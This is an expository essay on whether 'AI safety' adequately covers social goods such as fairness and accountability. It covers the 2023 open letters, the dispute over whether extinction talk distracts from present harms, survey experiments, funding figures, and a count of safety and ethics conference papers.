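# Is AI Safety Enough for the Good of Society? Eight Cases

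## What critics mean when they say AI safety is not enough

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. In the narrow sense, the term means work against a few dangers from highly capable systems, such as systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, systems that escape human control, and misuse for weapons or cyberattacks. In the broad sense, it means all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including discrimination. Governments took up the term in late 2023, when the United Kingdom held an international AI Safety Summit and the United Kingdom and United States each announced an AI safety institute. Critics responded that an AI system could be labeled "safe" and still be bad for society.

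Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, gave one of the plainest versions of this objection in *AI Safety* (2024). He asks readers to imagine an AI system that rejects a job applicant for reasons that track her gender or race. The system has no bug and nobody has hacked it. Almost everyone would condemn this harm, but he doubts that "AI safety", as governments and companies were using the phrase, would address it.

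### The rejected applicant

Deepak P starts with the everyday meaning of "safe", a state in which nothing unexpected or undesirable visibly happens, and applies each part of it to the applicant's case.

If safety means quality control, developers test their software and fix bugs until it works as they expect. Such testing would probably miss the applicant's case, because nobody told the system to check whether its reasons correlate with gender or race, or expected it to, so it works as specified. A stronger reading of safety also includes protection against attackers, but the applicant's case involved none. Under this reading, companies practise "red teaming", in which their own staff attack a system before release to find its weak points, and the American institute set up a working group under that name.

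That leaves undesirable operation, and whether a safety regime catches it depends on whether anyone can see it. The applicant has to notice that the system disadvantaged her, and then she usually has to prove it, but any proof is inside a system that gives no reasons. A safety regime that responds to visible harm but requires no one to make harm visible would not stop the system.

Deepak P calls the applicant's harm "misalignment" because the system does not reflect the public consensus that nobody should suffer for a protected characteristic. Alignment can mean that a system does what its operator wants, or that it also takes account of everyone else, and he clearly means the second. Alignment in either sense is a central topic of AI safety, so a safety researcher could reply that he has described a safety failure. That reply would not answer his point about visibility.

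He develops it by considering three things developers could disclose: their source code and training data, the objective built into the system (which might be efficiency, less waste or simply profit), and a justification for every decision. He thinks that European data protection law attempts the first and third to some extent, and that the safety debates had hardly touched any of the three. The American executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety results with the government, but this leaves the applicant no better informed.

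Deepak P acknowledges that official documents mention wider goals. The British institute's founding paper, for example, warned that AI could "concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". But he complains that the operational parts of such papers contain no means of reaching these goals. He concludes that racist policing software, discriminatory insurance pricing and gig-work systems that set poor wages could continue under a "veneer" of safety. He offers little evidence for this conclusion. He observes that the heads of large technology companies were enthusiastic about AI safety and infers that the idea did not threaten their position. They may also have been enthusiastic because they believed the dangers were real.

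### Three claims that need different evidence

The essay contains three separate claims, which critics often run together.

The incompleteness claim is that safety work does not cover some important social goods. A critic can test it by reading definitions, research agendas and rules, or by counting the topics that published papers study, to see what is missing. It is the easiest of the claims to establish and the least damaging. Fire codes don't cover rents, for example, and that is not a fault in them. A gap in safety work becomes a problem when no other field, agency or law covers the missing good, so the critic also has to check whether one does.

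The displacement claim is that safety work takes attention, money or room within institutions away from those goods. Testing it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to establish. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a letter in the journal *Science*, pointed out that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current systems. The timing suggests displacement, but a company that wanted to save money might have cut those teams anyway. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor, mentions that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team. Whether Google lost an ethics group or moved its work into a larger team depends on what the staff did afterwards.

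The false reassurance claim is that the label "safe" makes people accept systems that do structural harm, which arises from the institutions and incentives around a system, often with no visible malfunction. This "veneer" claim is about beliefs and decisions. Supporting it would require evidence that buyers, regulators or courts scrutinized systems less because of the label, or an experiment in which people judge the same system with and without it. Deepak P offers neither. The claim is also independent of incompleteness, because safety work could have enormous gaps and mislead nobody, provided that nobody takes "safe" to mean "good".

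### The goods in question

Most research on these goods is called AI ethics, which studies harms of AI to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how the two fields diagnose the same failure differently. Safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the social arrangements the system has copied and amplified, and ask whose interests the objective served in the first place.

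A system is fair if it does not unjustifiably disadvantage any group in how it treats people or divides benefits. A hiring tool that scores women lower than equally qualified men is unfair, no matter how accurate it is on average.

Democratic accountability is a relation in which those with power must explain their decisions to the public or its representatives, who can impose consequences. The frontier safety frameworks of AI developers, published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, show what its absence looks like. *Whose Safety?* (2026) objects that such frameworks come out of internal design, with no democratic deliberation or consultation of communities. A company might write an excellent framework, follow it to the letter, and later rewrite it with no vote but its own. (Fairness is missing from most of them too. Nvidia's is one of two exceptions that *Whose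 Safety?* lists: "unlawful discrimination at scale" goes to an independent ethics committee for mandatory review.)

Distributional harm is loss caused by how gains, burdens, work or power are divided, even when the system works as intended. In Deepak P's gig-work example, an algorithm maximises the platform's profit, as intended, but leaves workers with wages they cannot live on.

### A quarrel over the word

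Whether safety leaves these goods out depends on how broadly one defines it. The broadest serious definition comes from the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025). In *What Is AI Safety?*, they count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, work on bias, privacy loss and economic harm belongs to the field as much as work on bioterrorism does. They admit that researchers often define safety broadly but then work with a narrower idea, either that safety concerns catastrophe from future systems or that it is a branch of engineering and should use engineering's methods.

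Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition of AI safety by two tests: whether it explains why the field's recognised topics belong together, and whether it helps to reduce harm. They argue that the catastrophic reading does badly on the first test, because much of the field experiments on present models and because small and large harms share causes. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contained. The engineering reading would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power. For the second test, they imagine three research communities, one for each definition, and conclude that the community which ranks projects purely by expected harm prevented will prevent the most harm. Work on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority there but could still earn it on merit, though they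 suspect that it would not.

This argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, because a community that could rank all projects correctly would of course do best. People in a wide field may compare unlike problems badly, split into camps and lose political support, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini say little about those risks.

Their definition also has explicit limits. Questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and neither does justice for people whom a system has already harmed, or transparency valued for its own sake. Yet they count "private concentration of power" among the topics of safety. Under their definition, safety research covers the damage that concentrated power does, but not whether anyone has the right to hold it.

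The same distinction applies to the applicant's case. Preventing the next biased rejection is safety work, but giving this applicant an explanation she can understand and perhaps contest, which researchers call algorithmic recourse, might not reduce future harm at all. So even the widest definition of safety leaves out part of the openness that Deepak P wanted. Safety researchers do a lot of work on the internal computations of models, so he was too sweeping when he wrote that safety debates hardly mention visibility. But they do that work mainly to predict and steer the models, which is little use to the applicant.

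*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts with safety science, the discipline behind industrial standards for cars and electronic control systems. In that field, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The paper argues that, compared with this definition, "safety" in AI has undergone concept creep, a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of words such as "bullying" and "trauma". The word has expanded from injury and severe psychological damage to milder harms, such as effects on mood and wellbeing. It has also expanded to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People who want to keep "AI safety" for extinction risk often treat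 that as the original meaning, but by the safety engineers' definition it is also an expanded use.

Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether widening the concept of safety is progress or regress. They argue that a wider concept prompts risk managers to look at more of what a system does. It also improves safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, because the developer has to spell out which harms the argument covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. They weigh these benefits against the quarrels between factions and a loss of precision. They warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept risks becoming "operationally meaningless".

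In an earlier draft, *Risk of What?* (2025), Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues extend AI safety from physical harm to psychological harm but no further. Their reason is mainly methodological. In a risk assessment, an analyst identifies a hazard, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. For abusive output from a chatbot, the analyst can diagram the causes on one side and the consequences on the other, and place a control on each path, such as adversarial testing before the event or a limit on use after it. Nobody knows how to do this for the erosion of democratic norms, which is slow and indirect and depends on politics as much as on software. They therefore assign systemic harms, including discrimination, to a wider category of "ethical AI".

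The argument is stronger for democratic erosion than for bias, because an auditor can already compare a hiring tool's rejection rates for men and women, though scholars dispute whether any such number captures fairness. The proposal also has an odd result for a rejected applicant. She could still count as a safety case if the rejection distressed her enough, even though her distress is hardly what made the rejection wrong.

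Each side also fears that the other's definition will help companies mislead the public. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that a developer can talk about distant catastrophe while resisting effective regulation. Fearnley and Habli report the opposite concern, that if safety includes every valuable property, a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. Both tricks seem possible, but the false reassurance claim still lacks evidence such as a documented case of either.

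### One agency for everything

Albergotti argues that a wide definition of AI safety is impractical. He asks readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm, were also responsible for workplace discrimination, the retraining of laid-off workers, the safety of every product and the carbon emissions of every workplace. He argues that no agency or profession has the capacity for all of that, and that none should have such broad responsibility for AI.

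Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different problems and so need different names. Albergotti adds a political reason for separate names. Content moderation and diversity divide American parties, and work against bioweapons, which need not, would gain the same opponents if it shared their name.

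The comparison is a good one, but Albergotti leaves out that the workplace-safety agency can ignore discrimination only because the United States has another body, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, to deal with it. Similarly, a narrow AI safety is harmless only if somebody else is responsible for the rest of the job and has the powers and money to do it.

Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed the history in the same article. In her account, academic researchers and company trust-and-safety teams had always understood safety broadly, and the British institute tried to narrow it to technical questions about future systems. She also doubted the political argument, because fraud against older people and algorithmic surveillance of workers worry both parties.

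Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar call the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argue that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI. Such an approach involves studying an AI system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. According to Valenzuela and Harding (2024) in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Lazar said at Stanford in November 2023 that deep technical work must be combined with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power relations. On this view, a safety team that had examined only the applicant's model would still need to find out who bought it, what they wanted from it and what happens to complaints.

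At the same workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT argued that technical safety research, by its own logic, leads to questions of inclusion. He built on a formal result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. In that result, an agent cares about several independent features of the world, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, but can specify only some of them, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, in the objective that a machine optimises. Under mild assumptions, the machine will eventually reach states that are arbitrarily bad by the agent's full standard, because it sacrifices the unspecified features to raise the specified ones. Safety researchers use results like this to explain why a badly specified objective is dangerous.

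Hadfield-Menell then supposes that each feature matters to a different person, and that the designers of a system, such as a recommender system, leave one person's feature out of the objective. The same mathematics applies, so the person left out misses the benefits and eventually becomes worse off than before. If this holds, fairness in the choice of objective is a safety problem in the narrowest technical sense. Members of the audience questioned how well the result applies to real systems, where features are rarely independent. If what one person cares about tends to rise with what another cares about, a system designed to serve only one of them may also benefit the other. The result shows how leaving people out can harm them, but it does not establish how often this happens.

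### How far the official definition reaches

If "AI safety" is meant in the narrow sense, the claim that it is incomplete is true almost by definition, because a field limited to catastrophe, misuse and loss of control does not cover biased hiring. If the term is meant in the broad sense, the claim is debatable, and official usage shows how debatable it is.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions are unreliable output and loss of control. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment, and the report discusses its effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. This last group includes harms that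 involve neither misuse nor malfunction, such as a translator losing her work to a system that translates well.

The definition used to be wider. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed bias among the malfunctions, and its systemic risks included market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where they thought rigorous analysis would help most because uncertainty is high. They acknowledge the change in a footnote, and they name a scientific panel of the United Nations among the bodies whose assessments should consider the broader concerns. The rejected applicant's case therefore counted as a safety matter in the first edition but not in the second. Whether she is worse off as a result depends on how good those other assessments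 are.

Even the first edition's list leaves some things out, because it lists only risks. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. A woman whose village never gets useful medical AI is no worse off than she would be without AI, so she has been harmed only if harm means having less than a fair share. Risk assessment, with its hazards and controls, is much better suited to cases where AI makes people worse off than to cases where they get less than a fair share. The 2025 edition partly addressed fair shares by treating the gap between countries in AI research and development as a systemic risk, according to the summary in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). But calling the gap a risk does not settle who should receive what. Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini,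 who define AI safety most broadly, exclude research on human flourishing, such as using technology to create new forms of political representation.

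## The open letters of 2023 and whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The displacement claim, that safety work takes attention or money from other social goods, became a public dispute in the spring of 2023. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Over the next eleven weeks, two groups of researchers and executives warned that AI might end human civilisation. Other researchers replied that these warnings drew attention away from people AI was already harming.

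### Two appeals and a reply

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the first warning, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. The signatories, who now number more than 31,000, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes and public funding for technical safety research.

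Several of the dangers listed in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) were social. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and whether nonhuman minds might one day replace humanity. They added that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But they did not mention discrimination, and the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to systems already on the market. An employer with a biased hiring tool could have kept using it, at least until new liability rules arrived.

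In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of ever larger language models. The institute had cited their work, and on 31 March they answered the letter in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They named three harms that companies were already causing: exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

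The four asked for laws that would require companies to label synthetic media and disclose their training data and model architectures, and would hold them accountable for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants at automated borders, gig workers, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. They did not want a pause because, in their view, debating speed meant accepting the companies' choice of direction and arguing only about "how fast to run".

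Their complaint that the letter addressed none of these harms was overstated, because both groups called for watermarks and objected to letting technology executives decide. They differed more over the purpose of regulation. The institute mainly wanted to control future systems, while the four wanted to control present companies. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

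The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, issued the second warning on 30 May. In a single sentence, the signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and two of the most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked for no law, pause or budget. In the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would show how many experts shared that concern.

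The sentence mentions no present harm, but Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named some in the press release. He wanted governments and industry to confront extinction while they also dealt with misinformation, malicious use and disempowerment. On 27 June, four weeks after the statement, *Nature*'s editors still urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

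### If extinction would end every other concern

The usual defence of such warnings is the priority argument, and its best-known version is in Tegmark (2023), *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay in *TIME* magazine. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, asks readers to imagine that an asteroid is heading for Earth and that half of all astronomers give it at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He thinks nobody would refuse to discuss it for fear of distracting from climate change. He lists many present harms of AI, including bias, job losses, inequality and the concentration of power, and supports more work on all of them, but argues that if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, kills everyone, "all other risks will stop mattering".

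Hinton made a similar case when he left Google in early May 2023. Korn reported for CNN, in *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*, that Hinton did not sign the pause letter because he thought China would carry on if America stopped. But he told Reuters, according to Fortune (2023), that the risk was existential and close enough to justify "putting a lot of resources" into it. He also told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

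Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee who organised protests there, responded to Hinton's remark in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She said that AI's current harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers are existential for them. She is right that a person can lose everything while humanity carries on, but Hinton was comparing the number of people at risk, and she does not address that comparison. She also said that she saw no evidence of consciousness in these models, but Tegmark's argument does not depend on consciousness. He argues that a superintelligence would be dangerous because it was competent and had the wrong goals.

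Tegmark's conditional statement is true. Nobody can be treated fairly or hold a government to account after extinction, so survival is necessary for every other social good, but it does not produce any of them. People can survive for centuries under a dictatorship, and a world that avoids every AI catastrophe could still contain the biased hiring tool. The priority argument therefore does not refute the claim that safety is incomplete.

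The value of the next dollar spent on preventing extinction depends on how much it lowers the risk, as well as on the size of the catastrophe. Suppose that a grant of $1 million lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average. Each life costs $125, which hardly any charity could match. If the same grant lowers the probability by only one in a billion, each life costs $125,000, and many health programmes in poor countries do much better. Nobody knows how to measure which figure is closer to the truth. Returns also fall as a field grows, so someone who ranks extinction first could still find that the next dollar does more good elsewhere.

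The asteroid comparison has two further weaknesses. First, astronomers can calculate an orbit, while estimates of AI risk are guesses that vary with the survey. Tegmark reports that half of AI researchers give extinction at least a 10% chance. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave outcomes of that kind a 5% chance. Either number would justify serious work. Second, identifiable companies build AI, whereas nobody builds asteroids. Rules that make those companies disclose what they do and pay for the damage could therefore serve both people who fear extinction and people who fear discrimination.

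### The roots of the idea

In their reply to the pause letter, the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers blamed a "dangerous ideology called longtermism". Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people could live in it. The researchers associated the Future of Life Institute with hopes of enhanced posthumans who colonise space. They also noticed that the letter's footnotes gave eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic" effects, although its effects had already been catastrophic.

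Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended this criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), a paper in the journal *First Monday*. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings with technology. They argue that the movements inspired both the companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work, and the people who warn that AGI might kill everyone. They say that both groups expect either utopia or apocalypse, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the companies avoid accountability for harm to marginalised people.

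The standard reply is that an idea's origin does not settle its truth. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were committed eugenicists, and researchers now use correlation to detect discrimination. Whether people will lose control of AI depends on what the systems can do and on who supervises them. The worry also does not require longtermism. The calculation above counts only people alive today, and Hinton told CNN that he became alarmed when he realised how smart the systems were getting.

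Still, origins matter here, because nobody can observe an extinction in advance and the public has to rely on expert judgement. Agreement among a thousand experts counts for less if they learned from the same books and depend on the same donors. The Musk Foundation, for example, was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, according to Reuters. This is a reason to seek outside opinions, and the 2023 statement did have signatories from pandemic research and climate science.

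Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. Engineers test a product against a defined purpose and defined conditions of use. A system meant to do everything has neither, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems for narrow, specified tasks, which many people who fear extinction could accept.

### What extinction headlines did to readers

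In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, four AI researchers suggested a way that talk of extinction could displace present harms. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and other researchers from mass surveillance or disinformation. This assumes that the attention would otherwise go to other AI problems. It might equally replace attention to taxes or sport, and interest in one danger of a technology might lead people to the others.

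Hoes and Gilardi tested the assumption on the public in three survey experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 participants through the online platform Prolific, balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody took part in more than one experiment. The February experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the May experiment had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the June experiment had 4,800 in the United States.

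Hoes and Gilardi put each participant in one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, on AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences between the groups would come from the content, not the writing.

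Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up two things, so in the second study they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact if the outcome occurred. The third study used all three questions. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the studies, and adjusted their *P* values because, with so many tests, some would look significant by chance.

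The extinction headlines did raise fear of extinction. On a five-point scale, perceived capability of causing existential risks rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, and both effects survived the adjustment. On a ten-point scale in the third study the rise was 0.31, which did not survive it. If distraction occurred, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen at the same time:

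| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

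Six of the seven estimates are positive, and the only one clearly different from zero shows people becoming more worried about present harms. The one negative estimate is for impact in the second study, where the extinction headlines may have made bias or misinformation seem less grave by comparison. But that effect narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's 95% confidence interval, calculated from the unadjusted *P* value, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall of even a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

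In every group of the third study, participants also rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equally for impact. The paper's title is a little stronger than its result, which is a lack of consistent evidence for distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

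The experiments measured ratings straight after a single reading, so they could not detect a slow change over months of coverage. More importantly, a participant could rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but an editor with one front page, or a committee with one free afternoon, has to choose between them. If extinction crowds out discrimination in the news, it does so when editors pick stories, and the experiments did not test that step because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines.

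People can also be concerned about a risk without acting on it politically. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public lastingly, partly because people avoid thinking about their own death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for their view that nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, arouse more concern. They want to mobilise the public, so the result suits campaigners who need a better message. If the result holds, though, talk of extinction may have roused the public too little to draw much energy away from other causes.

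### Funders, legislators and companies

Grants are easier to count than attention. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year between the same dates. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on the present harms of AI, without saying over how many years.

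These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding after the open letters. They do not show what the foundations would have given without the letters, and foundations can take many months to change what they fund. The two sides also have partly different donors. Money that the Musk Foundation gives to the Future of Life Institute would probably not have gone to DAIR, so a larger budget for the institute need not shrink DAIR's. Displacement is more plausible where a single body, such as a government research council or a company's policy team, divides a fixed budget.

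The actions of governments and legislators in 2023 are mixed evidence for the claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, notes that by late 2023 existential risk had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Yet President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The British AI Safety Summit fits the claim better, since three of its four roundtables on risks concerned subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

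The British organisers explained that existing international and national processes were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. The strength of that defence depends on how well those processes work. The House of Lords took the critics' side. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe. The same paper argues that neither camp has adequately described the harm AI does in poorer countries, and it points to organised misinformation in Kenya that predates large language models.

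Companies' motives are the hardest to judge. Many critics suspect that executives talk about extinction to advertise their products' power and to keep regulators away from present abuses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this suspicion into parts and examines whether extinction talk causes each supposed effect and whether that effect would lead to neglect of present harms. Investment in AI did surge, for example, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and the surge may itself have caused the fear of extinction. Companies also publicly express strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

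The paper concedes to the critics that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well divert attention from current harms. It also concedes that extinction talk can distract when it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist and explicitly plays down present harm. The pause letter does not fit that description because it discussed propaganda, jobs and liability, but Hinton's remark about Gebru comes much closer.

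### From the pause letter to 2026

The people who warn of extinction have since widened their demands. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, jointly proposed three US policies to address both current and future harms. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), with more than 134,000 signatories, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is a democratic one that the 2023 pause letter lacked. It would keep the ban in place if the public did not want superintelligence, even if every expert considered it safe.

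In March 2026, the institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, in which a broad coalition objects to companies replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in "unaccountable institutions". The four "Stochastic Parrots" researchers made nearly the same complaint about power in 2023, when they also dismissed superintelligence as imaginary. People who expect AI to take over and people who consider that a fantasy can both support limits on the companies, though they will disagree about which limits matter most.

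Researchers still disagree about whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented social, economic and environmental harms. The review accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention an open question. Researchers could investigate this by comparing grant totals and hearing agendas before and after the spring of 2023, in countries where politicians took up the extinction warnings and in countries where they mostly ignored them.

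## What published AI safety research studied from 2020 to 2025

Research papers are easier to count than editors' decisions or regulators' attention, and counting them shows which topics safety researchers publish on and whether ethics research shrank while safety research grew. In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro did this using the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences, which published 97.5% of the papers, cover machine learning or natural language processing (software that handles human language). The other three specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI.

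Silva and Oduro asked whether safety research deals with racism against Black people. They started from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats wealthy white men as if they were all of humanity. From this they derived three expectations about the papers and stated which results would contradict each. For example, they expected research on racial harm to be absent from the conferences where safety papers appear. Their counts are still useful to readers who reject Wynter's theory.

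### Sorting the papers

A paper counted as AI safety if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. It counted as AI ethics if it was mainly about harms to people and groups, including an unjust division of benefits and burdens. Work on the reliability of narrower systems, such as an image classifier that must handle blurred photographs, formed a separate class, and everything else counted as general machine learning.

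Silva and Oduro chose this narrow definition of safety because developers use it in their own safety frameworks to decide when a company must act. They also set rules for borderline cases. They classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics, unless the papers treated bias mainly as a safety problem of the most capable models. They classified interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal computations produce its output, as safety even when it used a toy model.

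A language model from the DeepSeek family classified each paper by its title and abstract. In unclear cases, it kept the paper as safety or ethics, because a later stage could remove papers but not recover them. This left 8,374 papers. A second DeepSeek model read those again with longer instructions, judged how central safety or ethics was to each paper, and recorded its topic, methods and any mention of harm to people. It confirmed 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

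To check the labels, the researchers ran Gemma 4, a model from another family, on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first stage. They agreed 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people, and also 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to confirm the paper. The figure for centrality means less, because most papers passed that test and the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and ranges from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.70 for harm but only 0.46 for centrality. One researcher then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the study's labels in 96. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so this check could not catch mistakes they shared.

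### What safety papers measure

Interpretability, red teaming and alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour to what people want, account for 72% of the safety papers. The emphasis changed over the period. In 2020 more than half of safety papers tried to understand models, while by 2025 about 60% tried to attack, test or constrain them. The methods and evidence also differ sharply from those of ethics papers:

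| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers typically run a model on a test and compute a score. Such a test could show that a hiring model ranks women lower, but not what an employer does with the ranking or what happens when a rejected applicant complains. Ethics researchers study people and institutions more often, but they also rely mostly on automated metrics.

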